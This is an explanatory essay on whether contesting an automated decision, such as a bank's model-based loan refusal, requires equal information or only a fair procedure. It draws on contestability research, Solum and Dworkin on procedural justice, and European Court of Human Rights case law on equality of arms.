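# Does contesting an automated decision require equal information or only a fair procedure?

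## What it means to contest an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or comes close to making. Banks use such systems to grant loans, employers to sift job applications, governments to check benefit claims, and online platforms to remove posts or close accounts. The decision-maker is the organisation that uses the system and answers for its decisions, even if it bought the software elsewhere. The affected person is whoever the decision is about. The decision-maker nearly always knows more about how the system reached its result, and lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how far that gap must narrow before the affected person has a fair chance to object.

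In a hypothetical case, a woman asks her bank for a car loan. The bank runs her application through a scoring model, a program trained on data about past borrowers that gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The bank treats this score as the chance that she will repay, and lends only above 0.60. Her score is 0.42, so the bank refuses. She thinks the refusal is a mistake. What would she need to get it changed?

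How she can contest the bank's refusal depends on what, if anything, went wrong. The bank may still list a debt that she paid off two years ago. Its records may be right, but its model may misjudge people with irregular incomes. The score may depend on something the bank should not use, such as her neighbourhood. Or the refusal may be sound. She cannot tell which from a letter with her score on it.

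"Mistake" also has two meanings here, which Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) separate formally in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Let τ be the bank's threshold, x the applicant's true details and p(x) the true probability that someone with those details repays. The bank's rule is to lend when p(x) > τ, but nobody knows p(x), so the bank uses p̂(x̃), a model's estimate computed from the details it has on file. If p̂(x̃) is below τ while p(x) is above it, the refusal breaks the bank's rule, and they call it epistemically contestable. If the applicant would in fact have repaid, the refusal is normatively contestable, whatever the probabilities. A refusal can be normatively contestable without being epistemically contestable. For example, a bank that refuses everyone whose true chance of repaying is 0.42 follows its rule each time, but 42 of every hundred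 people it refuses would have repaid. Under both meanings, whether a refusal is a mistake depends on the bank's own aims, not on whether 0.60 is a reasonable threshold.

### Explanation, recourse and audit

Contestability is the affected person's ability to challenge a decision before someone who can change it, with a real chance of correcting an error. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, and treats the surrounding legal procedures as a background condition. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) includes those procedures in its definition, which covers an explanation, a way to object, and a review process. The broader definition is more useful for the loan applicant, because good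 evidence doesn't help her if nobody at the bank has to look at it.

Lyons and colleagues drew on submissions that organisations made to the Australian government in 2019, when it proposed contestability as a principle of AI ethics. Of the 116 published submissions, 65 mentioned contestability. The submitters disagreed on whether it matters in itself or only as a means to accountability, fairness or autonomy. They largely agreed that it protects individuals against a stronger party, and most envisaged the procedures already used for human decisions, such as an internal complaint followed by an ombudsman, a tribunal or a court. Only a couple considered how a person might contest a decision within the system itself. Most submissions came from universities and businesses, so the study is much better evidence of what institutions expect than of what people subject to the decisions want.

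An explanation gives the reasons for a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a loan applicant who learns that the lender turned her down for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". She now understands the refusal, but she still cannot check the ratio, try out a correction or see how the lender treated similar people. The lender chose what to tell her, whereas in a challenge she would have to direct the inquiry herself. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which shows that it was right by some norm.

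*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs within their control, such as income. The usual tool is the counterfactual explanation, in which the decision-maker chooses and states a change in the data that would have changed the result, such as "with $5,000 more income we would have approved you". Recourse is valuable because one refusal can upset a person's whole plan of life. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) gives the example of someone who needs a loan to buy a car to reach a job to support a family. That paper uses the term more broadly, for any dependable way of getting bad decisions reversed.

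But recourse in the narrower sense assumes that the refusal was correct. If the bank has the applicant's debts wrong and she follows its advice to earn $5,000 more, she will spend a year meeting a demand that nobody should have made. Huang and Grote add that advice and challenges require different facts. Useful advice concerns things a person can change, while the strongest grounds for a challenge are often things she can't, such as her race or age. They also observe that advice assumes cooperation, whereas a decision-maker facing a challenge may have reasons to hide the error.

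An audit checks a system across many people and can find faults that no single refusal reveals, so Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, recommend audits alongside individual review. But an audit does little for one person. As Stewart remarks, an applicant cannot use an aggregate finding of "3% disparate impact" (a gap in outcomes between groups) to overturn her own denial. Individual review, in turn, can leave an unlawful system running, as happened with Australia's robodebt scheme. For four years the government matched welfare payments against tax returns and sent out automatic debt notices. The law required the government to prove each debt, but it pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Some recipients won at a tribunal, yet the scheme continued until a class action led the government to concede that it was unlawful.

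### The steps of a challenge

Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail: no reasons, no evidence, no forum, no standard, and no remedy. Lyons and colleagues add an earlier step, finding out that a decision was made.

For a refused loan, that step is easy. It is harder for agentic decisions, which an AI agent reaches in several stages rather than from a single score. The agent may act for one person and affect another, as when a booking agent cancels a stranger's travel. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. They found that 37 clearly provided for recording what the agent did, but only one clearly provided a way to challenge it. The count covers only what developers publish, so it may miss complaint channels they don't describe. Still, an operator can have a complete log while the stranger has no notice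 or reference number to use in a complaint.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, note that a person needs information to understand a decision, to judge whether it is worth contesting, and to have grounds for contesting it. Reasons may help her understand the decision without giving her sufficient grounds to contest it. The Houston school district ended teachers' contracts based on a statistical score of their pupils' progress. The teachers persuaded a court that they had no meaningful way to challenge the score, because the company behind it kept its method and source code as trade secrets. They lacked evidence access, which is the ability to check, compare or test a decision, as distinct from hearing the reasons for it.

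An applicant who has evidence also needs somewhere to present it. When the English exam regulator Ofqual set final grades by algorithm in 2020, students had no process for appealing them, according to Pursuit (2021), the University of Melbourne's research magazine. They protested in the streets instead, and the authorities went back to teachers' assessments. An appeal process can also exist formally but fail in practice. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, in which 230 had appealed against a removal and many of those had received no instructions or no reply.

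The forum that hears a challenge needs a standard for judging it, or the reviewer can do as he likes. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and they set the bar for contestability at the first, lower threshold. The lower bar matters to someone who can show that her file looks odd but not what the right score would have been. The standard must also settle who has to prove what. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, a 2025 article, argues that the operator should have to demonstrate that the decision was fair. Huang and Grote observe that in practice the affected person has to find the error.

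The remedy comes last. Under Australian administrative law, which Lyons and colleagues take as a model, a tribunal that reviews the merits can make a fresh decision, while a court that reviews legality can only send the case back to the original decision-maker. As an example of a failed remedy, Stewart describes a credit bureau that admits a mistake but leaves the record unchanged.

### A scale of information

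The loan applicant could hold six kinds of information, which run from what a bank gives up easily to what it guards most closely.

| Information | What the applicant has | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Word of the refusal, of the model's part in it and of how to object | Decide to object |
| Reasons | The main factors, perhaps with the score and the threshold | Answer the stated grounds |
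| Her own input data | The income, debts and history on which the model scored her | Find a false entry |
| Ability to test the system | A way to submit altered inputs and see the new result | Find out whether her neighbourhood or a disputed debt moves the score |
| Comparable cases | Results for similar applicants | Show unequal treatment |
| The model itself | The program, with the records of how the bank built and checked it | Look for faults in the design |

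Access to evidence starts with the affected person's own data. The ability to test means counterfactual testing, in which she submits altered inputs and, unlike in a counterfactual explanation, chooses the alterations herself. Stewart proposes this as a right, and Huang and Grote propose something close to it. Both proposals cap the number of queries.

Sufficient information is enough for a person to know the case against them and answer it. For a loan applicant, this includes at least her own data, and how much more she needs depends on her complaint. If a debt record is out of date, she needs only her data and the reasons for the decision. If she suspects that her score depends on her neighbourhood, she needs to be able to test the system. If she suspects that the bank favours other applicants like her, she needs to see their cases. Procedural fairness requires less information, only notice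 and reasons, but it also requires a chance to be heard and an impartial reviewer with power to change the result.

Information parity means that the affected person can see and use the same relevant information as the decision-maker. It lies at the top of the scale, or strictly speaking a little beyond it. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) studied lawsuits over AI and similar systems and found that one side typically has seven things the other lacks: the model, the data, the documentation, the logs of its use, expertise, computing power, and the software tools for analysis. A bank that handed over only the model would therefore still be far ahead of the applicant. Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often substitute for another, so good documentation and enough computing power to run tests may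 make up for not seeing inside the model. The scale's order therefore reflects how much the bank discloses better than how much the applicant learns.

### Knowing less, and being less able to use it

The model, data, documentation and logs on that list are information, while expertise, computing power and tools are means of using it. The applicant has less of both than the bank, and the inequality of information needs a different remedy from the inequality of skill.

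Huang and Grote give an example of the inequality of skill on its own. A hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that his diet is the reason. The usual link between a vegan diet and fatigue is iron deficiency, but it probably doesn't apply to him because he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He has every fact he needs, but to turn those facts into an argument he would have to know some nutrition and some haematology, and most patients know neither. The example also shows that the hospital can be ignorant too, because its model did not account for his thalassaemia.

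Disclosure alone can leave a well-funded party struggling too. In their copyright suit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* and other newspapers received two virtual machines for searching the company's training data. The *Times* reported spending more than 150 hours searching. The results on one machine were then lost, and each side blamed the other.

A person contesting a decision can get skill from someone else. Huang and Grote would give affected people case workers, and the 21 people whom Yurrita and colleagues interviewed about a planned Amsterdam system for detecting illegal holiday lets wanted support from the city and from others in the same position. An AI advocate, an AI system that prepares or argues a challenge on the affected person's behalf, might supply skill cheaply. But an advocate who sees only the refusal letter has no more information about the decision than the letter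 contains. Skill and information are not entirely separate, since a good advocate knows what to ask for and can learn more from a few test results. Skill can also count against a person. Cen and colleagues describe the 2015 Chubbs case, in which a Californian appeal court denied a defendant the source code of a DNA-analysis program partly because the defence had already shown that it understood the method.

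### Three positions

One view is that the applicant needs the same information as the bank. A bank that can see everything will always have an answer ready, and she cannot object to a fault she has no way of seeing. The closest legal idea is equality of arms, the fair-trial rule that neither party may be at a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case, though this requires less than parity because it rules out only substantial disadvantages.

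Another view is that someone contesting a bank's decision needs only enough information to contest it, even if the bank knows more. The difficulty is who judges what is enough. If what she needs depends on what went wrong, someone, usually the bank, has to decide what to show her before anyone knows what went wrong.

On the third view, a fair procedure alone is enough. The person receives notice, reasons, a hearing and an impartial reviewer who can change the result and examine the model on her behalf. This view requires the least work from her and the most from the reviewer. It also depends heavily on what counts as "reasons". An Australian statement of reasons must include the findings of fact and the evidence for them as well as the reasoning, so a procedure that gives reasons this full already provides much of what the second view requires.

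If the bank's mistake concerns an old debt that any careful reviewer would check, the applicant wins under all three positions. They lead to different outcomes when the fault lies in how the model scores people like her. She cannot find that fault in her own file, and a reviewer who trusts the score has no reason to look for it.

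## Philosophical arguments about what a fair procedure owes people

How much information a bank should give a loan applicant depends on why it owes her a procedure at all. It might owe her one because a procedure helps it decide correctly, because hearing her out shows her respect, or because she needs some reason to accept a decision against her.

### Getting the decision right

The political philosopher John Rawls classified procedures by whether there is a right result apart from the procedure, and whether the procedure is sure to reach it. *Procedural Justice* (Solum, 2004) starts from this classification to build a theory of civil lawsuits. When two people share a cake, the right result is equal slices, and having the person who cuts pick last secures it. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice because the court should convict the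 defendant if and only if he did it, but no rules of evidence guarantee that. Gambling is pure procedural justice because there is no right result apart from the rules, so whatever fair bets leave each player with is fair.

A loan decision resembles a criminal trial because there is a right result, set by the bank's own lending rule, that no model or review is sure to reach. The bank therefore can't justify a wrong refusal just by showing that it followed every step, although a casino could justify a gambler's loss that way. Anyone who thinks a fair procedure is enough must hold either that nothing better is possible or that the procedure has value apart from its results.

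If accuracy is all that matters, the bank owes the applicant only the information that makes errors less likely, at a cost proportionate to the stakes. Her own data easily passes this test. Solum observes that each party to a dispute may know facts the other doesn't, and she is the person most likely to notice that the bank has listed a debt she no longer owes. An expert reviewer could probably make better use of the model's program than she could. On this view, a wholly secret review would be acceptable if it were accurate enough, but the applicant would be owed equal information if nothing less exposed the errors.

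### Respect

Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, defends the idea that process matters regardless of the result. In passages that Solum quotes, he observes that people distinguish losing from being treated unfairly, and connect unfair treatment with not being taken seriously as persons. He concedes that this intuition may be a delusion, since people are used to presenting a wish to win as a complaint about the process.

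To respect the applicant in this way, the bank would have to tell her that it refused her, explain why in words she can follow, and listen to her answer. It would have to give its real reasons, because a stock phrase meant to end the conversation would insult her further. But it would not obviously have to let her test the model, much less ensure that she knows as much as the bank does, since a doctor can fully respect her patients while knowing far more than they do.

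Solum doubts that dignity alone can support a theory of procedure. In his view, a sham trial is unjust however much the defendant takes part in it, and dignity by itself has about the value of good manners, which is not enough to outweigh a right to the correct result. He also thinks dignity cannot be the source of an entitlement to take part, because keeping someone out of a meeting insults him only if he was already entitled to attend.

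In *A Matter of Principle*, Dworkin (1985) similarly doubts the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe's view that consulting people about what is done to them is part of treating them as persons. Dworkin accepts that people mind faceless decisions, but he treats this as an ordinary harm to weigh against other considerations unless someone can show that it is a distinct wrong. He is troubled, however, by the case of a man whom the state punishes without trial for a crime that everyone is certain he committed. The man seems to suffer an injustice, although there was no risk of error. Dworkin suspects that this has to do with the judgement on the man's morals, but leaves the question open. If his suspicion is right, a bank owes more of a hearing to a customer whose account it closes for suspected fraud than to an applicant it rejects for earning too little.

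### Accepting a decision that may be wrong

Solum's own theory starts from what he calls the hard question of procedural justice: how can someone regard herself as bound by a judgment that she has good reason to think mistaken? He answers that she must have had the right to participate, which includes observing, presenting evidence and arguments, and learning the reasons for the decision. If she had that right, she can't complain that the tribunal never considered her side, even if she chose not to participate. The procedure's usual accuracy is not enough, because it was not accurate for her. Her satisfaction is not enough either, because officials can produce it by manipulation.

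The legal economist Louis Kaplow suspects that people who value being heard really value accuracy. People who complain about not being heard have usually lost, and he doubts that anyone would value a hearing that could not change the result. Solum agrees that such a hearing would be worthless, but it doesn't follow that a hearing's whole value lies in its effect on the result. An election in which votes couldn't affect the outcome would also be worthless, yet democracy matters for more than the quality of the laws it produces.

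Solum uses a thought experiment to argue that participation requires sufficient information. He imagines a secret criminal court with reliable verdicts, which he names Star Chamber after the old English tribunal. In one version, the defendant may watch but not speak. In another, he may submit a statement but learns nothing about the proceedings. Solum finds both unfair, and he writes of the second that a meaningful say requires enough knowledge of the proceeding to identify what matters to the people deciding. An applicant who writes to the bank about her steady job, not knowing that an old debt lowered her score, is in much the same position as the second defendant.

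Relevant facts may also lie outside the system's data. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which makes recommendations for government AI, gives the example of a disability benefit that the law grants for "medical necessity". The people who run the system should not presume that its factors are the only way to show medical necessity, and applicants should be able to raise relevant facts it omits.

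Solum's principles guarantee an "equal and meaningful opportunity" to present evidence and arguments, and rank this above accuracy, but they do not require equal information. A court can allow each side thirty written questions without making them equally well informed. His theory concerns final and binding judgments in civil lawsuits. A benefits agency that demands repayment resembles a court in this respect. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't ask the applicant to obey anything, and she can try another bank, so the argument from legitimacy applies less strongly to her, at least until every lender relies on the same score.

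### No right to the most accurate procedure

Dworkin begins by asking whether an innocent person's right not to be convicted gives him a right to the most accurate criminal trial possible. If it does, and juries of twenty-five would be slightly more accurate than juries of twelve, then every trial by twelve jurors is an injustice, even if the larger juries would be far more expensive. A state also could not spend money on roads while spending more on its courts would make them more accurate.

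He then imagines the opposite, a "cost-efficient society" that never knowingly convicts the innocent but chooses all its trial rules by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Punishment causes suffering, which Dworkin calls bare harm. An innocent person who is punished also suffers an injustice, which he calls moral harm. When a state wrongly executes a sick old man for treason, the bare harm may be small but the moral harm very great. Dworkin finds the cost-efficient society morally inconsistent because it recognises moral harm when it refuses to convict people it knows are innocent, but leaves that harm out of its cost-benefit analysis.

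Dworkin's middle position is that people have a right to procedures that give the risk of moral harm its proper weight, and a right to have that weight match the one used in the rest of the law. If a safeguard lowers the risk of a wrong result by Δr, and the wrong result carries bare harm B and moral harm M, the authority should adopt the safeguard when Δr × (B + M) exceeds its cost. The cost-efficient society sets M at zero, and Dworkin suspects the US Supreme Court of doing the same in the balancing test of *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The formula is a simplification, since Dworkin does not suppose that anyone can measure moral harm, but it shows why he treats the right as one to a certain weight and not to a fixed level of accuracy. An authority may care a great deal about injustice and still reject a very expensive safeguard, but if it rejects a free one, it evidently cares almost nothing about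 injustice.

Dworkin's main example concerns disclosure. After an informer falsely accused a woman of cruelty to her children, she asked the child-protection charity that took the report for the informer's name. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused, because people would report less abuse if they feared exposure. Dworkin argues that she had no automatic right to the name, but that the court could not consider only what was best for the public. In his view, it had to ask whether the danger of injustice to her, given its normal weight, was greater than the loss to children from fewer reports.

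Dworkin's test defeats a general right to equal information, if the reason for that right is accuracy. An applicant can't demand the bank's model merely because seeing it would make a review somewhat more accurate. The bank may answer that disclosure would expose other customers' records or help people game the score. But the test also rules out secrecy that avoids no real burden. Showing her the data the bank holds on her, her score and the main factors would burden it very little, so Dworkin would have to count a refusal as a wrong. As such burdens shrink, the bank can owe her more. Once it can easily let applicants resubmit altered inputs, it needs a better reason for not doing so.

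His defence of imperfect procedures also rests on conditions that banks seldom meet. He thinks it is fair to accept some risk of error if a legislature sets the rules in advance and all citizens are about equally likely to suffer from the risk and to share in the savings. He accepts that this is never exactly true in practice, but thinks people can object when the rules concentrate the risk on a distinct group. A bank writes its own review procedure and keeps the savings. If its model misjudges people with irregular incomes, those people bear the risk every time.

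Dworkin's discussion of *Bushell* bears on whether people may challenge a model or only its use in their own case. At a public inquiry into a highway through part of Birmingham, the British government let objectors argue about local conditions but not about its national traffic forecasts, which it later admitted were inaccurate. The House of Lords upheld the restriction, and Dworkin sees no flaw in that because nobody had a right that the highway not be built. An organisation that uses a scoring model also applies general predictions to individual cases. But Dworkin distinguishes *Bushell* from social security, where the legislature has said who is entitled and a mistaken refusal is an injustice. By that reasoning, a benefits claimant has a stronger claim to question the model than the objectors had to question the forecasts. The loan applicant is somewhere between them, because she has no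 right to a loan but may have a right that the bank not refuse her because of her race.

### Information as a relative good

None of this answers the best argument for parity, which concerns the two sides' relative positions. The value of one side's evidence in a dispute depends on what the other side holds, whereas a medicine does a patient the same good whatever his neighbour takes.

Suppose the applicant brings payslips showing steady earnings, which would persuade a reviewer on their own. The bank has run twenty tests on altered versions of her application. Twelve support the refusal, and eight suggest the model undervalues irregular incomes. The bank presents only the twelve. She has the same information as before, but it is now much less persuasive, and she can't ask for the other eight tests because she doesn't know they exist. The example also raises a problem for the idea of sufficient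 information. If sufficient means enough to answer the case against her, then she needs more information as the bank can use more against her, and if the bank can use everything it has, she needs access to nearly all of it.

Solum argues that equal rights to speak do not guarantee a correct result. "Inputs count", he writes, because even the fairest trial can go wrong if nobody presents the crucial information. He is objecting to theories, inspired by Jürgen Habermas, on which a result is correct if it comes out of a debate that everyone could join on equal terms.

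The weakness of the argument is that taking information away from the stronger side also produces equality. A rule could bar the bank from relying on anything it has not shown her. That would stop it from surprising her with the twelve tests, but it would not make the bank disclose the eight, and it might make the review less accurate. Solum gives an example in which plaintiffs and defendants each face a 0.1 risk of being wronged by a procedure. He accepts a change that lowers the risk to 0.05 for plaintiffs and zero for defendants, because both groups are better off, though their risks are now unequal. He is also wary of the "level playing field" metaphor, because a sports field should be level so that the athletes' skill decides the match, whereas the lawyers' skill should not decide a lawsuit.

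So equal information seems to matter because the better-informed side can otherwise mislead the reviewer, and a narrower duty could deal with much of that problem. The bank would have to disclose whatever it relies on and anything it holds that counts against its case. The applicant would then get all twenty tests without getting the whole model. But the bank would still judge what counts against it, and a bank that never ran the tests would have no results to disclose.

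### When the reviewer investigates

The applicant would need less information if the reviewer did not depend on the two sides for evidence. An ombudsman might open the bank's files, rerun the model and hire an expert. He would know much more than she does, but he would not use it against her, and he could find the eight tests himself. She would mainly need to know enough to tell him what the files don't contain and what looks wrong.

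An applicant whose case an ombudsman investigates would still need some information from him. In another of Solum's thought experiments, a creditor sues you over a debt, and the court won't let you take part but appoints a competent guardian who makes good decisions on your behalf. You lose, and you know that the court made a mistake. Solum thinks you would have good reason to deny that the judgment was legitimate. An ombudsman who investigates thoroughly but shows the applicant nothing puts her in a similar position. He could avoid this by telling her what he has found before he decides, so that she can respond. Early laboratory studies cited in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025) also found that people want to put their own case.

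Often, though, the first person to look at a complaint works for the organisation that made the decision. The reviewer is then also the opponent, so the reply to the argument for parity no longer works. This is true even if the reviewer is honest, because, as Solum observes, people tend to form views of the facts that favour the interests they are partial to, which is one reason societies need procedures. The applicant is arguing before someone who has all the bank's information and a stake in the result, and no third person is there to notice what the reviewer leaves out.

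Equal information wouldn't fix this either. Even with every document, she would still have to persuade the bank that it was wrong. She needs a way to appeal to an outside reviewer, and enough evidence from the internal review, including any that goes against the bank, to make her case there. The less the reviewer can investigate independently, the more evidence she needs to provide.

### A right to contest, and its limits

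Kaminski and Urban (2021) turn these ideas into a legal proposal in *The Right to Contest AI*. American plans for regulating AI had focused on governing whole systems in advance, through measures such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban argue that individuals should also have a right to contest AI decisions. They model this right on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure against the government, and would apply it to private companies too. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, already recognises such a right.

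They sort possible designs by two distinctions. The first is whether the law sets a rule, which fixes in advance what each side must do, or a standard, which leaves the details to whoever applies it. The second is whether the law gives people only a procedure or also a substantive right that determines when they should win. They illustrate the resulting four types with existing systems.

| | Procedure only | Procedure and substantive right |
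|---|---|---|
| Rule | US copyright takedowns, where a user can answer a complaint with a counter-notice | US credit card disputes, where the law defines billing errors |
| Standard | The GDPR's general right to contest an automated decision | The EU's "right to be forgotten", which weighs a person's interests against the public's |

The design of a procedure affects how much information a person needs. Someone who disputes a card charge can succeed with very little, because the law lists the errors and makes the card issuer investigate. Fixed rules also suit organisations that handle millions of disputes. But nobody can list in advance every way a scoring model might go wrong. A general standard can cover unforeseen faults, though it lets the bank decide, at least at first, what a fair review involves.

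Some scholars doubt that individual rights are the right tool. Solove (2023), in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, argues that lawmakers often expect such rights to achieve far more than they can. Solove and Hartzog (2024) agree with Kafka that the individual's powerlessness is the problem, but argue that giving individuals control is the wrong remedy. Wu (2023), in *Beyond Free Markets and Consumer Autonomy*, makes a similar criticism about credit. Wu traces discrimination by lenders' AI to unjust relations in how data is produced and circulated, and argues that a focus on individual dignity obscures this. Wu would instead give people a collective property right in data. A successful individual appeal corrects only one person's score, even if the model marks down a whole neighbourhood.

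The usual reply is that appeals help to find faults in the system, and Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) call contestability a valuable way to discover systemic errors. A more principled reply draws on Danielle Citron's work. Her *Technological Due Process* (2008) observed that American administrative law had separated making general rules, which agencies did with public participation, from deciding individual cases, which they did after hearing the person concerned. Automated systems combine the two. An agency could once tell a claimant that she was too late to dispute a general rule because the public had already had its say. If the rule took shape inside the software, the public had no say, and her hearing may be the first chance anyone has had to question it.

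The reply holds only if somebody acts on what the appeals reveal. Robodebt continued after recipients won appeals, so a useful right would require the decision-maker to recheck everyone affected by the same fault. Even that right would not fully answer Wu's complaint. Suppose the model correctly predicts that people in a neighbourhood repay less often, because lenders there overcharged them for years. The applicant could see everything the bank sees and find no error to report. She would need a law against using such a prediction, which no reviewer of her case could provide.

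## Equality of arms in court, and what courts accept in place of disclosure

Courts have long had to hold fair hearings between opponents with very different amounts of information or money. Their rules apply to courts and bodies much like courts, so they do not directly govern a bank that reviews its own refusal. But the rules limit how unequal a hearing may be, and some let the better-informed side keep information secret if it gives up something in return.

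The main European rule is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries. It entitles everyone to a fair hearing when a court decides a criminal charge against them or a dispute over their "civil rights and obligations". The article does not mention equality of arms, which the European Court of Human Rights developed as part of what "fair" means.

### Two witnesses to one agreement

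The usual wording of the test comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1993). Dombo, a Dutch company, claimed that its bank had orally agreed in December 1980 to raise its credit limit by 1.6 million guilders and had then frozen its accounts. The bank denied the agreement. Only Dombo's managing director and the manager of the bank's local branch had been at the meeting. Dutch law at the time did not let a party testify in its own case, and the courts treated the director as the same party as his company. The branch manager could testify because he was only an employee. Dombo dismissed its director so that he could testify too, but the judge decided that the dismissal was a sham, and Dombo lost in the Dutch courts after the branch manager testified.

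By five votes to four, the Strasbourg judges held that it was unfair for the Dutch court to hear only one of the two men, since they had negotiated as equals. Each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case, including its evidence, without being at a "substantial disadvantage" compared with its opponent. The judges refused to award Dombo damages, though, because they could not know whether it would have won if its director had testified. His testimony might simply have left the Dutch court with two opposite stories.

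Judge Martens, who dissented, called the wording "not particularly fortunate". He feared readers would take it to promise both sides substantively equal chances of success, which would require courts to adapt their rules of evidence to help the weaker side. In his view, equality of arms in a civil case can only be formal, with both sides getting the same opportunity to present their arguments and evidence. He thought Dombo had been given that opportunity. The Dutch court had heard six of Dombo's witnesses, was free to discount the branch manager's testimony because he worked for the bank, and had ruled against Dombo mainly because nobody had put such a large agreement in writing.

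The Dutch rule was formally equal, since neither party could testify for itself. It hurt only Dombo, because a bank acts through employees, who could testify, while a small company acts through its owner, who could not. When a loan applicant contests a bank's automated decision, a rule that lets each side submit whatever evidence it holds is also formally equal, but it helps the bank far more. On Martens's reading the applicant has no complaint, while the majority's reading at least lets her raise the rule's practical effect on her.

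The majority's test is comparative. If Dutch law had barred both negotiators from testifying, Dombo would have had just as little evidence but would not have been worse off than the bank. legalblog.ie's *Equality of Arms [ECHR]*, a summary of the case law, lists other breaches of this kind, such as an appeal that the other side never received and a time limit that ran against only one party.

A second rule, the right to adversarial proceedings, can be breached even when both parties have the same information. In *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997), a lower court sent comments on an appeal to the Swiss federal court without showing them to either party. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach because parties must be able to read and answer anything submitted to influence the court's decision.

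Neither rule requires the two sides to have equal information. The *Dombo* test concerns each side's chance to present its case, not what it knows, and nobody suggested that Dombo should see the bank's internal notes. The European Court of Human Rights came closer to the question of unequal information in *Yvon v. France* (2003), a case about compensation for land that the state had taken. A government official advised the French court on the land's value, and his opinion carried great weight with the judge. He could search the register of property sales freely for comparable prices, while the owner had only limited access to it. The European Court found a breach of equality of arms. Its reasoning combined the official's better access to data with his influence over the judge, so the case does not establish that unequal data alone is unfair. It is still a useful precedent for an applicant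 who wants to see how a bank treated comparable borrowers.

### Who decides what stays hidden

Criminal courts require more disclosure. Prosecutors must hand over all the material evidence they hold, including evidence that helps the accused. A prosecutor who held twenty test results, as the bank did, would have to disclose all of them.

The duty to disclose evidence has exceptions, and the case law is largely about who may apply them. In *Rowe and Davis v. United Kingdom* (2000), prosecutors in a murder case had withheld evidence without telling the trial judge. The defence did not know that an important witness was a police informer who had received a reward. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that national security or the safety of witnesses can justify secrecy, but not that the prosecution alone could assess how important the withheld evidence was to the defence.

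On the same day, the court found the trial in *Jasper v. United Kingdom* fair by nine votes to eight. The trial judge had examined the secret material and ruled that it should stay secret, the prosecution had not relied on it, and the defence had been able to argue for disclosure as far as it could without seeing it. But in *Edwards and Lewis v. United Kingdom* (2004), the court found the judge's inspection insufficient, because the judge also had to decide a disputed question of fact to which the hidden evidence may have related.

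These rulings help to answer who should judge what information is sufficient. The party that benefits from secrecy may not judge it alone, and whoever sees the hidden material should preferably not decide the facts without hearing the other side's reply. A bank that chooses which factors to list in a refusal letter is in the position of the prosecutors in *Rowe and Davis*. The analogy is limited because prosecutors act for the state and a convicted person may go to prison. In civil disputes between private parties, the duty to disclose depends mostly on national rules of procedure, which vary widely.

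### Experts, lawyers and money

Disclosure may also come too late to be useful. In *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), a couple sued a hospital over their daughter's death after a series of operations. The French court appointed a medical expert to examine how the doctors had used an anaesthetic. He interviewed hospital staff without telling the parents when, and he relied on documents they had not seen. They could criticise his report afterwards, but the Strasbourg judges found this insufficient. The expert had to answer the same question as the French court, in a field its judges did not know, so his report was likely to settle the case. The parents therefore needed to take part while he was still forming his opinion.

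A credit score may influence a reviewer in much the same way if it answers the question under review and the reviewer cannot check it. The bank may not be able to defend the process by saying that the applicant can comment on the score, since the parents in *Mantovanelli* could also comment and the court still found the proceedings unfair.

*Steel and Morris v UK* (2005), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned legal help. Helen Steel was a part-time bar worker who earned about £65 a week when she had work, and David Morris was an unemployed single father. Both were associated with London Greenpeace, a small campaigning group that handed out a leaflet called "What's wrong with McDonald's?". It accused the company of destroying rainforest, selling unhealthy food and exploiting children through its advertising, among other things. McDonald's hired seven private investigators to infiltrate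 the group, and they attended more than forty of its meetings. In 1990 it sued five people for libel. It later dropped its claims against three of them, while Steel and Morris continued to defend the case.

English law offered no legal aid for libel and required the two defendants to prove that the leaflet's statements were true. They defended themselves against experienced libel lawyers, with occasional help from volunteers and about £40,000 in donations. The trial lasted 313 days, the longest in English history at the time, and they lost on much of the leaflet. The European Court of Human Rights found that the lack of legal aid had deprived the defendants of an effective chance to present their case and had contributed to an unacceptable inequality of arms.

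The judges said that a government need not spend public money to secure total equality of arms, provided that neither side is at a substantial disadvantage. They also accepted that the law could require Steel and Morris to prove that what they had said was true, even though the company knew far more about its own business than they did. But they found it unfair to impose that burden in a huge and complex case without legal aid.

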